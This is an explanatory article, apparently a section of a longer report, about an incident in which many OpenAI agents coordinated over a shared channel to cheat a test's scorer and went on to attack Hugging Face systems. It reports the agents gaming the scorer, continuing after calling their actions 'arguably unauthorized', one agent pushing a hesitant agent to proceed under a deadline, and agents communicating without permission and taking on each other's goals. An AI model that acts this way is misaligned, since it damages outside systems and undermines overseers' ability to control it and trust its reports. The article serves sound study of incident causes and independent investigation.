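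Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents used the channel and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. They originally aimed to beat the test's scoring system. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate the incident, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI says that many of them already had the answer they needed but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. The version OpenAI used made no such check, so the extra effort didn't help them.

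The agents' skill at finding and exploiting flaws made the attack possible, and defenders want the same skill. Recognising that the attack was wrong did not reliably prevent it. One agent described the activity as "arguably unauthorized", then considered that its goal was a solution. Another concluded that it should not harm real systems and paused, but a different agent told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another. In contrast, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes an agent that judged another's activity malicious and declined to take part.

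In Williams's terms, the agents that continued had the understanding that a moral incapacity requires but lacked the incapacity itself. The agent that declined shows that this understanding can also support a refusal, but one case isn't enough to tell how reliably it does.

OpenAI names four patterns, besides knowledge of hacking, that contributed to the attack: cheating to gain rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training reinforced it. On this account, the agents adopted a harmful plan because it seemed to lead to a reward, and their skill let them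 carry it out.

The incident can't show how much each cause contributed, because nobody trained a comparable model that lacked only the knowledge of hacking or only the rewards for cheating. A model that knew less about hacking could not have done the same damage, but it might have cheated in some other way. The incident also can't show how often agents would behave like this with normal safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but this is the company's assessment of its own protections.

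The outside investigation also had limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, another research group. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents' activity had lasted two months. The investigators used AI models to help analyse the agents' writing, and Wijk said that the agents' reasoning often swayed those models too.

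The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and examine their training data. The experts could then test whether the agents still attacked outside systems when the tasks were solvable, or when an agent could give up without losing a reward.
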